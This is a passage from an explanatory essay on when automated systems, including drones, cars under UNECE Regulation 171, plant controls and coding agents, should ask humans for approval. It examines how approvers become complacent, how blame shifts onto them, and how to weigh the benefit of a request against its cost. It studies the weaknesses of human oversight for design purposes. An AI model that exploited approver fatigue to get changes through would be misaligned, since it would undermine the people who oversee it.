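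With 42 students and five defects, both the size of the effect and its cause are uncertain. After the robot had marked 72 defects correctly, a student had good reason to expect no others, which would be complacency even if the student felt no temptation to leave work to a teammate. For designers of approval requests, the more useful result may be that neither the mouse records nor the students' own reports showed any sign of the problem. Requiring operators to scroll through a whole proposal before approving it might therefore do little to make them check it.

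Studies of human pairs suggest that seeing the first checker's answer affects how the second one works. In Cymek's two experiments, people searched images for rare targets either alone or in pairs, one after the other. When second inspectors could not see the first one's marks, they showed no sign of loafing. When they could see the marks, they spent less time than first inspectors, though they found as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. In both experiments the pairs found more targets than people working alone, so the second check was still useful even when the second inspector did less. In an earlier experiment that Cymek describes, however, people who reviewed a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors. This did not happen when the colleague was less reliable.

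An approval request shows the operator the machine's answer from the start, and good automation is highly reliable. For a few important decisions, the operator could instead choose a course first and then compare it with the machine's. Each of these decisions would take longer, and the operator would need enough information to choose without help.

### The sense of having caused something

Approving an action may also feel different from taking it. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, tested this with 13 people from a French aerospace laboratory, none of them with particular expertise in flying. Each watched a simulated aircraft follow its route until another aircraft appeared in the way. Somebody or something then had to choose a new heading, set it and engage it:

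| Version | Chooses the heading | Sets it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator in control | Person | Person | Person |
| Advice | Computer | Person | Person |
| Approval | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

After a delay of 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the conflict was over, and the participants estimated the length of the delay. People judge the gap between a deliberate action and its result to be shorter than the same gap after an involuntary movement, an effect called intentional binding. A longer estimate therefore suggests a weaker sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. After every nine trials, participants also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre.

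Estimates grew longer and ratings fell at every step from full control to full automation. The two measures moved closely together, with an average correlation of −0.84 within individuals. (At the shortest delay, the level of automation made no significant difference to the estimates.)

Some of this difference is accurate reporting, since people who did less had caused less. Under full automation, people also had no button press of their own, so they timed the delay from a light and a sound. Comparing the other three versions is more informative, because the person pressed the same button in each but had decided and done different amounts beforehand. People had less sense of having caused the result when they pressed the button to approve a finished decision than when they carried out the computer's advice by hand.

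Offering more choices might restore some of the operator's sense of agency. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes an experiment in which people had the strongest sense of agency when they could choose among many options and the weakest when they had only one. An approval request generally contains one option, but a planner could offer two or three workable routes and let the operator choose between them.

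It is unknown whether operators would then check more carefully. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* ties the sense of agency to feelings of responsibility and regret, which gives some reason to expect that they would. But Berberian and colleagues did not measure how well people caught mistakes. The students who inspected circuit boards after the robot also missed more defects than the others, even though they felt as responsible.

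### Who takes the blame

Organisations can also shift responsibility onto the approver. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human in a complex automated system to a car's crumple zone, which collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology and the people behind it, because the blame for a failure falls on a nearby operator who had little control over what happened.

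An approval rule makes such blame easy to assign, since the log records who approved each change and when. In the example of 1,000 requests, the first operator approves five bad changes and about 970 good ones. An investigator who opens the file on one of the five sees an operator who approved an obvious mistake, but not the roughly 970 good requests that looked much like it.

Olson describes the pilot's version of this as the "responsibility-authority double bind". The captain is legally and morally responsible for the flight but cannot always take the action the flight needs. The aircraft may physically prevent a manoeuvre. A planning aid may be so complex that nobody in the cockpit can judge its advice, which leaves the pilot with only nominal authority, or the automation may take too long to reprogram. In one survey Olson cites, more than three-quarters of the problems pilots reported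 in overriding automation involved reprogramming it, and the rest involved taking manual control.

An approver can be in the same position even with a working "refuse" button. If requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, or managers complain about each delay, the operator has to say yes in practice. Under the HAVEit project's rule that responsibility should not exceed authority and authority should not exceed ability, this would be a fault in the design of the job.

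The phrase "human in the loop" can hide such faults. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object that companies and governments use it to make AI decision systems sound safe without explaining what the human does. They quote Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms and argues that oversight policies allow agencies to "adopt flawed algorithms and to shirk accountability for any harms that result". The law can add an incentive, because some rights under the EU's data protection rules apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and an organisation may escape them by putting a person somewhere in the process.

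Wilson and colleagues also object to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In an engineer's control loop, information flows from sensors to a controller and instructions flow back to the machine, but a system that scores loan applications has no such return path. The objection does not apply to autopilots and drones, which have control loops that an operator can join, and they accept the phrase for these machines. Their practical advice, which applies to both kinds of system, is to ask what effect the human has, and what evidence supports the answer, whenever someone says that a human is in the loop.

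Adding a human approver does not always improve decisions and can make them worse. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in decision tasks and where the AI was better than the person. This is a demanding comparison, because an organisation may not know beforehand which of the two is better.

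### When accountability makes people more careful

Defenders of approval rules can reply that naming an approver gives that person a motive to examine the decision, because they expect to answer for it. They can also argue that without a named approver, blame may be spread so widely among the designers, managers and supplier that nobody is held responsible. Research on social loafing supports part of this argument, since people reduce their effort most when nobody can identify or evaluate their individual contributions.

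Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested the idea directly with automation. Participants flew a simple simulated flight with a computer aid that sometimes failed to report an event or gave wrong advice. Those who expected to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of omission and commission. Accountability for something else, such as speed of response, did not reduce these errors. The participants were students in laboratory sessions that lasted hours, so the experiment does not show whether the benefit would last over years of work.

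What people are held accountable for seems to matter more than whether they are held accountable at all. The 1,053 people who tested permission prompts knew they were being evaluated, though not on their approvals, and 86% of them let the dangerous command through. An organisation that investigates every delay but never reviews approvals is holding its operators accountable for speed.

Accountability measures also have to allow for the share of requests that are bad. Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers and auditing anyone who approves a long run of submissions. But if 1% of requests are bad, even a perfect reviewer will approve about 99 in a row between refusals, and an auditor who treats such runs as suspicious will encourage reviewers to refuse requests just to look careful. Punishing every wrong refusal pushes operators towards approving everything. Planted requests avoid both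 problems because they let a supervisor judge how well someone separates good requests from bad ones.

Holding people accountable also does not give them information they lack. Pilots who could not see that a runway change had deleted their altitude restrictions would have missed the deletion however strongly they expected to be held accountable for it.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in running critical infrastructure. According to Saghafian and colleagues' summary, overseers must have access to the system's capabilities and limitations, be able to detect and deal with problems, avoid relying on the system too much, and be able to stop it or change what it does. Article 14 names automation bias, and providers must design the system so that overseers can "remain aware" of the tendency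 to rely on its output automatically. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a requirement relevant to the double bind that Olson describes.

Under the Act as originally adopted, these duties would apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for most such systems and to August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

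Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of incidents with agents were, if anything, quicker to approve. The Act does not limit how many requests one overseer may have to answer in an hour, or require anyone to measure how many bad proposals the overseer refuses.

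## Deciding which changes are critical enough to need approval

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by classing fewer changes as critical. Operators start approving from habit if too many changes need approval, but if too few do, a harmful change can go ahead before anyone has looked at it. The airline pilots Olson and Sarter surveyed were more willing to give up consent for less critical tasks, but a designer still has to work out which tasks those are.

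### Six possible criteria

One familiar criterion is whether operators can undo the change. The McDonnell Douglas MD-11 airliner reconfigures its own subsystems after certain equipment failures, but Billings reports that its designers did not fully automate actions with irreversible effects on the mission. For example, a crew can reopen a valve that the automation has closed but cannot recover dumped fuel.

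Whether somebody is likely to notice a change and undo it before it does harm is a better test than irreversibility alone. Some irreversible changes are too minor to need approval, such as a drone using a little battery by flying ten metres the wrong way. The more serious problem is that reversible changes can still do harm. The crew at Cali could in principle have easily reversed the turn towards the wrong beacon, but they noticed it too late.

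The size of the possible harm matters too, which is why operators in the MIT drone simulator had to approve every weapon launch. But Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987), in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*, seem to draw the opposite conclusion about industrial plants. They write that in some abnormal situations the consequences are so serious, or the time to react so short, that designers cannot leave control to people. The two rules are compatible because requiring approval protects against wrong actions, such as a mistaken weapon launch, but makes missed actions, such as a reactor failing to shut down, more likely.

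Approval is practical only if the operator has time to judge the request, which can take half a minute even when the request is well presented. If a change is due in ten seconds, the operator can press a button but probably cannot judge the change, however serious it is.

Uncertainty is a reason to require human approval. Clare and colleagues think automation can plan a vehicle's path if it has moderately good information about the surroundings, but that setting priorities and interpreting camera images require a person. However, a system's own confidence estimate is a poor measure of uncertainty because, as they point out, planning software can consider only the measurable factors that its designers identified as important. For instance, the firing software in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had no basis for reporting uncertainty about a shot at a cancelled target. Designers therefore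 also need to list situations, such as the arrival of new orders, in which the software should request approval even if its confidence estimate is high.

A system could also request approval only for changes the operator does not expect. Levelling off at the altitude the pilot has just selected would need no approval, but climbing through it would. This would remove many routine requests, but the automation would have to infer what the operator expects. In certain phases of flight, according to Billings, the MD-11 tries to infer what the pilots intend and adjusts the aircraft and engines to match the recommended procedures. If an approval system relies on a wrong inference of this kind, it will make a change that surprises the crew without requesting approval. It is safer to treat any departure from the last plan the operator approved as unexpected.

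The last criterion is whether a change has side effects. Under this criterion, a runway change that also deletes the flight's altitude restrictions would need approval, while a simpler runway change might not. A rule based on command names would treat both alike. The computer can find deletions by comparing its stored data before and after the change, but this comparison cannot detect effects outside that data, such as a conflict with an aircraft that is not in it.

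### Weighing the benefit of asking against its cost

These criteria can conflict, so a designer needs some way to combine them. One option is to compare the expected benefit of a request with its expected cost. The system should ask if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *A* + *D* + *R*

Here *p* is the chance that the proposed change is wrong, *d* is the chance that the operator would catch a wrong change, and *L* is the loss avoided by catching it. On the other side, *A* is the loss from taking up the operator's attention, *D* is the loss from delay, and *R* is the expected loss from refusing good changes by mistake.

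Most of the criteria affect one of these terms. A change that somebody would soon notice and undo has a small *L*, even if leaving it in place would be disastrous. Uncertainty raises *p*. A hidden side effect lowers *d* unless the request shows it, and a deadline raises *D*.

The numbers below are invented. The operator refuses 2% of good requests, and each wrong refusal carries a loss of 250, so *R* is 0.99 × 0.02 × 250, or about 5.

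| | Operator with few requests | Operator with too many requests |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the change is wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the operator catches it | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Loss avoided | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| **Expected benefit of asking** | **50** | **10** |
| Attention | 5 | 5 |
| Delay | 4 | 4 |
| Mistaken refusals | 5 | 5 |
| **Expected cost of asking** | **14** | **14** |

Asking for approval is clearly worthwhile when there are few requests. If a large number of requests reduces the operator's chance of catching a bad change to 10%, the burden of the same request outweighs its benefit. The two are equal when the operator catches 14% of bad changes.

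The right-hand column is based on an overloaded operator who still reads every request and refuses some good ones. An operator who approves from habit would spend less time and make fewer mistaken refusals, so the loss from asking might fall from 14 to 6. Asking would still be worthwhile, but the gain would be 4 instead of 36. In that case, a designer would do better to remove other requests than to remove this one.

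The rule can also mislead a designer who applies it to one kind of request at a time. Suppose the operator gets 20 requests a day like those in the left-hand column, with a total gain of 20 × 36 = 720. The designer then adds 200 requests a day about minor changes. A bad minor change costs only 200, so each request has a benefit of 0.01 × 0.5 × 200 = 1. If a quick answer costs 0.5, every new request passes the test. But suppose the extra requests reduce the operator's chance of catching any bad change from 0.5 to 0.3:

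- The 20 serious requests now gain 30 − 14 = 16 each, or 320 in total.
- The 200 minor requests gain 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 each, or 20 in total.

The whole set of requests is now worth 340, less than half as much as before. The designer therefore has to compare whole sets of requests, including how each request affects the operator's attention to the others.

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied expected value to a related choice, whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their method requires the prior probability of a failure, the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the person and the machine, and the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions. If the benefits of right decisions are left out for simplicity, the better detector is the one with the lower value of

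P(failure) × P(miss) × cost of a miss + P(no failure) × P(false alarm) × cost of a false alarm

In the approval rule, a failure corresponds closely to a bad change, a miss to approving it, and a false alarm to refusing a good one. But Sheridan and Parasuraman choose between a person and a machine, whereas an approval rule adds a person to a machine that has already judged the change to be good. The person's value then depends on how many of the machine's errors they catch.

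Both methods require numbers that designers often lack. An organisation could estimate *d* from planted requests, and *p* by having experts examine a random sample of changes, including some that went ahead without approval.

For rare disasters, even good records may not be enough to estimate the probability of a wrong change precisely. Suppose a wrong change would cost 10 million and has a probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand. If the operator would catch half of such changes, the benefit of asking is between 5 and 500. Asking costs 14, so the designer can't tell from the rule whether to require approval. The designer might then require it to guard against the worst case. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value.

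### Small changes that add up

Suppose a drone must ask the operator before moving its search area by more than five kilometres. If the software compares each new area only with the previous one, the drone can move the area one kilometre in the same direction ten times, for a total of ten kilometres, without asking. If the software instead compares each new area with the last one the operator approved, the drone has to ask before the sixth move.

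The same problem affects spending limits. A software agent that can spend up to $100 at a time without approval could make forty purchases of $90 and spend $3,600. Adding a total limit of $500 would require it to get approval before the sixth purchase.

Running totals work only for quantities the designer thought to count. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice scenario, each step looked ordinary and no total got too large. The harm came from the combination of steps, so to catch it the software would have to track where the contents of the auditor's file came from.

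Each approval also resets the point from which the next change is measured. If the drone's operator approves the sixth step from habit, the drone can drift another five kilometres before it needs approval again. Showing the original search area next to the proposed one would make the drift easier to see.

Sometimes it makes sense to ask for approval of several steps together. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, sets conditions for approving cars that steer and control their speed while the driver remains responsible. In its original text, a manoeuvre is a change of path that takes the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel. A series of manoeuvres can count as one if they follow each other closely and serve a single tactical goal, such as changing lanes and then going through a junction, but not if they are well separated along a navigation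 route.

The driver can confirm a lane change and a turn together, which avoids two questions in quick succession and lets the driver judge the lane change with its purpose in view. The driver cannot, however, confirm every manoeuvre of the journey by accepting the route. The car must present the combined manoeuvres in a form the driver can understand.

### Mode changes that alter later commands

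Switching an autopilot from flight path angle mode to vertical speed mode may have almost no immediate effect on the aircraft, but it becomes dangerous when the pilot next enters "33", because the number now sets a vertical speed instead of an angle. A rule based only on immediate effects would class the switch as harmless, so the loss *L* has to include what later commands could do in the new mode. Billings mentions two accidents, to an Aeromexico DC-10 after it left Frankfurt and an Indian Airlines A320 landing at Bangalore, in which the automation worked as designed but in a mode that was unsafe in the circumstances.

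Asking the operator to approve every mode change would be excessive, because an autopilot may change mode each time it levels off. One practical test is whether the operator's usual inputs would now have a different effect. If so, the system can ask at once or wait until the operator makes one of those inputs. Waiting helps because by then the operator has a particular result in mind and can compare it with what the system is about to do. But if the operator makes no further input, the system never asks, so a mode change that is dangerous by itself, like the accidental go-around at Nagoya, needs an earlier question or warning.

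UNECE's regulation requires the driver's consent when a mode change gives the car more of the driving, but not when it gives the car less. The assistance system is off each time the driver starts the car, and only a deliberate action by the driver can switch it on. If emergency braking brings the car to a standstill, the system cannot resume control of the speed without the driver's input.

The system can stop assisting without the driver's consent when it detects conditions beyond its limits, but it must notify the driver immediately and withdraw its support in a controllable way. Requiring consent would make little sense, since the system could not handle the conditions even if the driver refused. A driver who is not paying attention may miss the notice, so the regulation also requires the system to inform the driver when it detects that it is approaching a limit.

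### Emergencies

In the earlier example, delay cost only 4. If each second of waiting instead cost 20 and the operator took ten seconds to answer, delay would cost 200 and asking would cost 210 in total. The benefit of asking would still be 50, so the automation should act without approval. Asking would be worthwhile only if a wrong action cost more than 42,000.

The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of its human factors design standard, similarly says that automation should not block a user's actions without a means of override unless the user has too little time to decide. It also advises against interrupting people when their workload is high or a process is at a critical moment, and suggests that some cockpit functions might hold their interruptions during take-off and landing. An approval request at such a moment can delay the operator's response to a more urgent problem.

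UNECE's regulation makes an emergency exception to driver approval. Normally, a car that proposes a lane change must not start it unless the driver confirms. But if the driver stops responding, the car must bring itself to a safe stop. On a highway, a car that normally asks the driver to confirm lane changes must also be able to move towards a slower lane or the emergency lane without confirmation, where this is possible and safe.

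The exception begins only after a series of warnings. Above 10 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked away from the road for five seconds. It must intensify the warning within another three seconds, and start the emergency response within ten more seconds if the driver still does not respond. The whole sequence takes at most 18 seconds, in which a car at 130 km/h travels about 650 metres. The emergency response has a measurable trigger and a fixed aim, and the driver has several chances to prevent it.

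Other emergencies are harder to recognise. A rule that let the Patriot system fire at incoming missiles without approval would also have let it fire at the British Tornado, which it had classed as a missile. An emergency exception can therefore remove the human check in cases where the automation has misjudged the situation. The exception is easier to justify when the automatic action leads to a safe state, as when a car stops or a plant shuts down, because a false alarm then usually causes delay or lost production rather than the destruction of a friendly aircraft.

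Automatic protection still needs operators. Rasmussen and Goodstein observe that designers are seldom completely confident in it, so they tell operators to check that it works and intervene if it does not. To do this well, operators need to know why the designers chose that protection. Otherwise they may override a correct automatic safety action, a mistake that Rasmussen and Goodstein call one of the major prediction problems in safety assessment.

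### Who draws the line

Rasmussen and Goodstein describe the control of a plant as teamwork between the designer, the operators and the automatic system. The designer may be absent, but their decisions, including which changes need approval, remain in the software and in the operators' training.

Designers have time to analyse dangerous events in advance, with better models than operators can use in a crisis. But they have to work with standard cases, such as a small or large break in a steam pipe, and real events vary much more. The equipment available also depends on maintenance schedules and repair mistakes. Rasmussen and Goodstein therefore consider it unreliable to use operators only to carry out the designer's plans. They see the operator as the designer's representative on site, who completes the design for situations the designer could not foresee.

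To judge when a change needs approval, the operator needs to know the reasons behind the design. Rasmussen and Goodstein explain that these reasons often go missing because the person who knew them has changed jobs, and someone then has to search the minutes of old project meetings. An approval list should therefore include the reason for each decision. For example, suppose the automation can close a valve without approval because a backup pump is normally available. An operator who knows this can require approval when the pump is out for repair.

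Operators also have reasons to shorten the list of changes that need approval, as many users of coding agents have done, because each request interrupts them, while a bad change may harm other people. A regulator can protect those people by setting limits that neither the designer nor the operator can change.

UNECE's rules on speed divide the decision between the driver, the manufacturer and the regulator. The driver can set a maximum speed, and the manufacturer may add a feature that lets the driver confirm or reject changes to it. But the regulation forbids a setting that always keeps the car's maximum a fixed amount above the detected speed limit. If the limit drops below the car's current maximum, the car must lower its maximum automatically. If the driver has chosen a speed below both the old and the new limit, the car must not change it automatically.

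Rasmussen and Goodstein describe a similar division in plants, where the designer's automatic protection can keep operations within safe limits while operators try to get the best production within those limits. This suggests a minimum list of changes that need approval, which operators can extend but not shorten.

### Lines drawn for drones, nuclear plants, weapons and software agents

In the MIT drone simulator, whether a change needs the operator's approval depends mainly on whether it affects the mission's goals. The operator approves the list of tasks, which Clare and colleagues call the strategic plan. The planner can change the tactical plan, which assigns those tasks to vehicles, without approval if the overall quality of the plan does not suffer. The vehicles can make these changes faster by communicating with each other than by waiting for the operator, and they can keep working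 if the link to the operator fails.

Rasmussen and Goodstein similarly describe a plant as a hierarchy, with its purposes at the top and its equipment at the bottom. In an emergency, operators first consider whether to move the whole plant to a safer state, then how to rearrange its functions, and only then what broke. Since different pieces of equipment can often serve the same purpose, a change of purpose is a natural point to ask for approval.

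But a change of means can matter too. If the only armed drone takes over a search on the far side of the map, the next attack may be late, and the planner's measure of quality may not reflect the delay. The simulator also requires approval for each weapon launch, even when destroying the target is already in the plan, so its designers combined a rule about goals with one about harm.

The 2020 revision of NUREG-0700, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidelines for reviewing control rooms, includes "operation by consent" and "operation by exception" among its levels of automation. The designer still has to decide which of a plant's functions belong at each level and defend that choice.

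US policy on autonomous weapons is less strict about human approval than the drone simulator's rules. The January 2023 version of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve every shot. Some autonomous weapons need a special review by senior officials before development and again before use. The directive makes an emergency exception to this review for certain supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

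Coding agents often use the type of action to determine when to ask for approval. These categories are easy to program, but they group harmless actions with dangerous ones, since a command can list the files in a folder or delete them all. The automatic check that replaced most of Anthropic's approval prompts uses the action's estimated risk instead. Users also reject plans more readily than single permission requests, which may mean that people can usefully judge a plan, like the drone operator's list of tasks.

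### From confirmation to notice in assisted driving

UNECE's regulation distinguishes three ways for a car to begin a manoeuvre. The driver can command it, the car can propose it and wait for the driver to confirm, or the car can notify the driver and start by itself. Driver-confirmed manoeuvres are a form of management by consent, and system-initiated manoeuvres a form of management by exception.

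The car may propose a driver-confirmed manoeuvre only for a justifiable reason, and it must give the driver enough time to answer. After the driver agrees, the car must check that the reason still exists and that the path is clear before it starts, so that it does not act on an outdated approval.

The original text, in force since September 2024, also mentioned system-initiated manoeuvres. It called for information at least three seconds in advance where possible (about 108 metres of travel at 130 km/h), but left most of the specific requirements blank. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2025), a record on a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists an adopted supplement that removed the mentions of system-initiated manoeuvres to reduce the risk of misinterpretation.

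Later amendments to the regulation have changed which manoeuvres need the driver's approval. The first series provided for system-initiated manoeuvres and for skipping requests to put hands on the wheel (GlobalAutoRegs, 2024). From 26 September 2025, it was binding on the countries that apply the regulation (United Nations, 2025). UNECE delegates endorsed a second series in January 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) records its adoption that June. According to *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026), from the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, cars can now perform manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. This applies to hands-off driving on motorways and hands-on driving on all types of road.

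Some delegates questioned the pace. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that China's representative asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough, and that Norway's raised a similar question. The chair of the task force that drafted the amendments replied that each new series added uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous one. The chair of the UNECE working party said the group would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway also objected that more hands-off driving and more system-initiated manoeuvres could bring assisted driving too close to automated driving, in which the system does all the driving.

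The expected-value rule raises the same question that China asked. Removing confirmation makes sense if the car rarely proposes a bad manoeuvre, or if drivers seldom catch the bad ones when asked to confirm them. Showing either would require records of proposals, refusals and near misses from cars that still require confirmation. The chair's reply addressed the purpose of the amendments but not how well drivers had supervised the earlier systems.

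Carmakers are preparing to sell more capable systems. In November 2026, Germany's vehicle authority approved a Mercedes-Benz system under Regulation 171 that can change lanes, merge and turn at junctions along a whole navigation route. Ashby's *Mercedes-Benz wins German approval for point-to-point assisted driving* (2026) reports that the company expects the harmonised rules to take effect in January 2027. EU member states may vote on Tesla's assisted driving system, possibly on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

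When a car no longer waits for confirmation, safety depends more on whether the driver is keeping track of what it does. The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's hands and eyes, but UNECE acknowledges that this cannot directly detect whether the driver is thinking about something else. A distracted driver who is looking at the road may therefore count as engaged, and the car could start to overtake after a notice that the driver did not take in. If confirmation were required, the car would stay in its lane until the driver responded, although the driver might still agree without checking.
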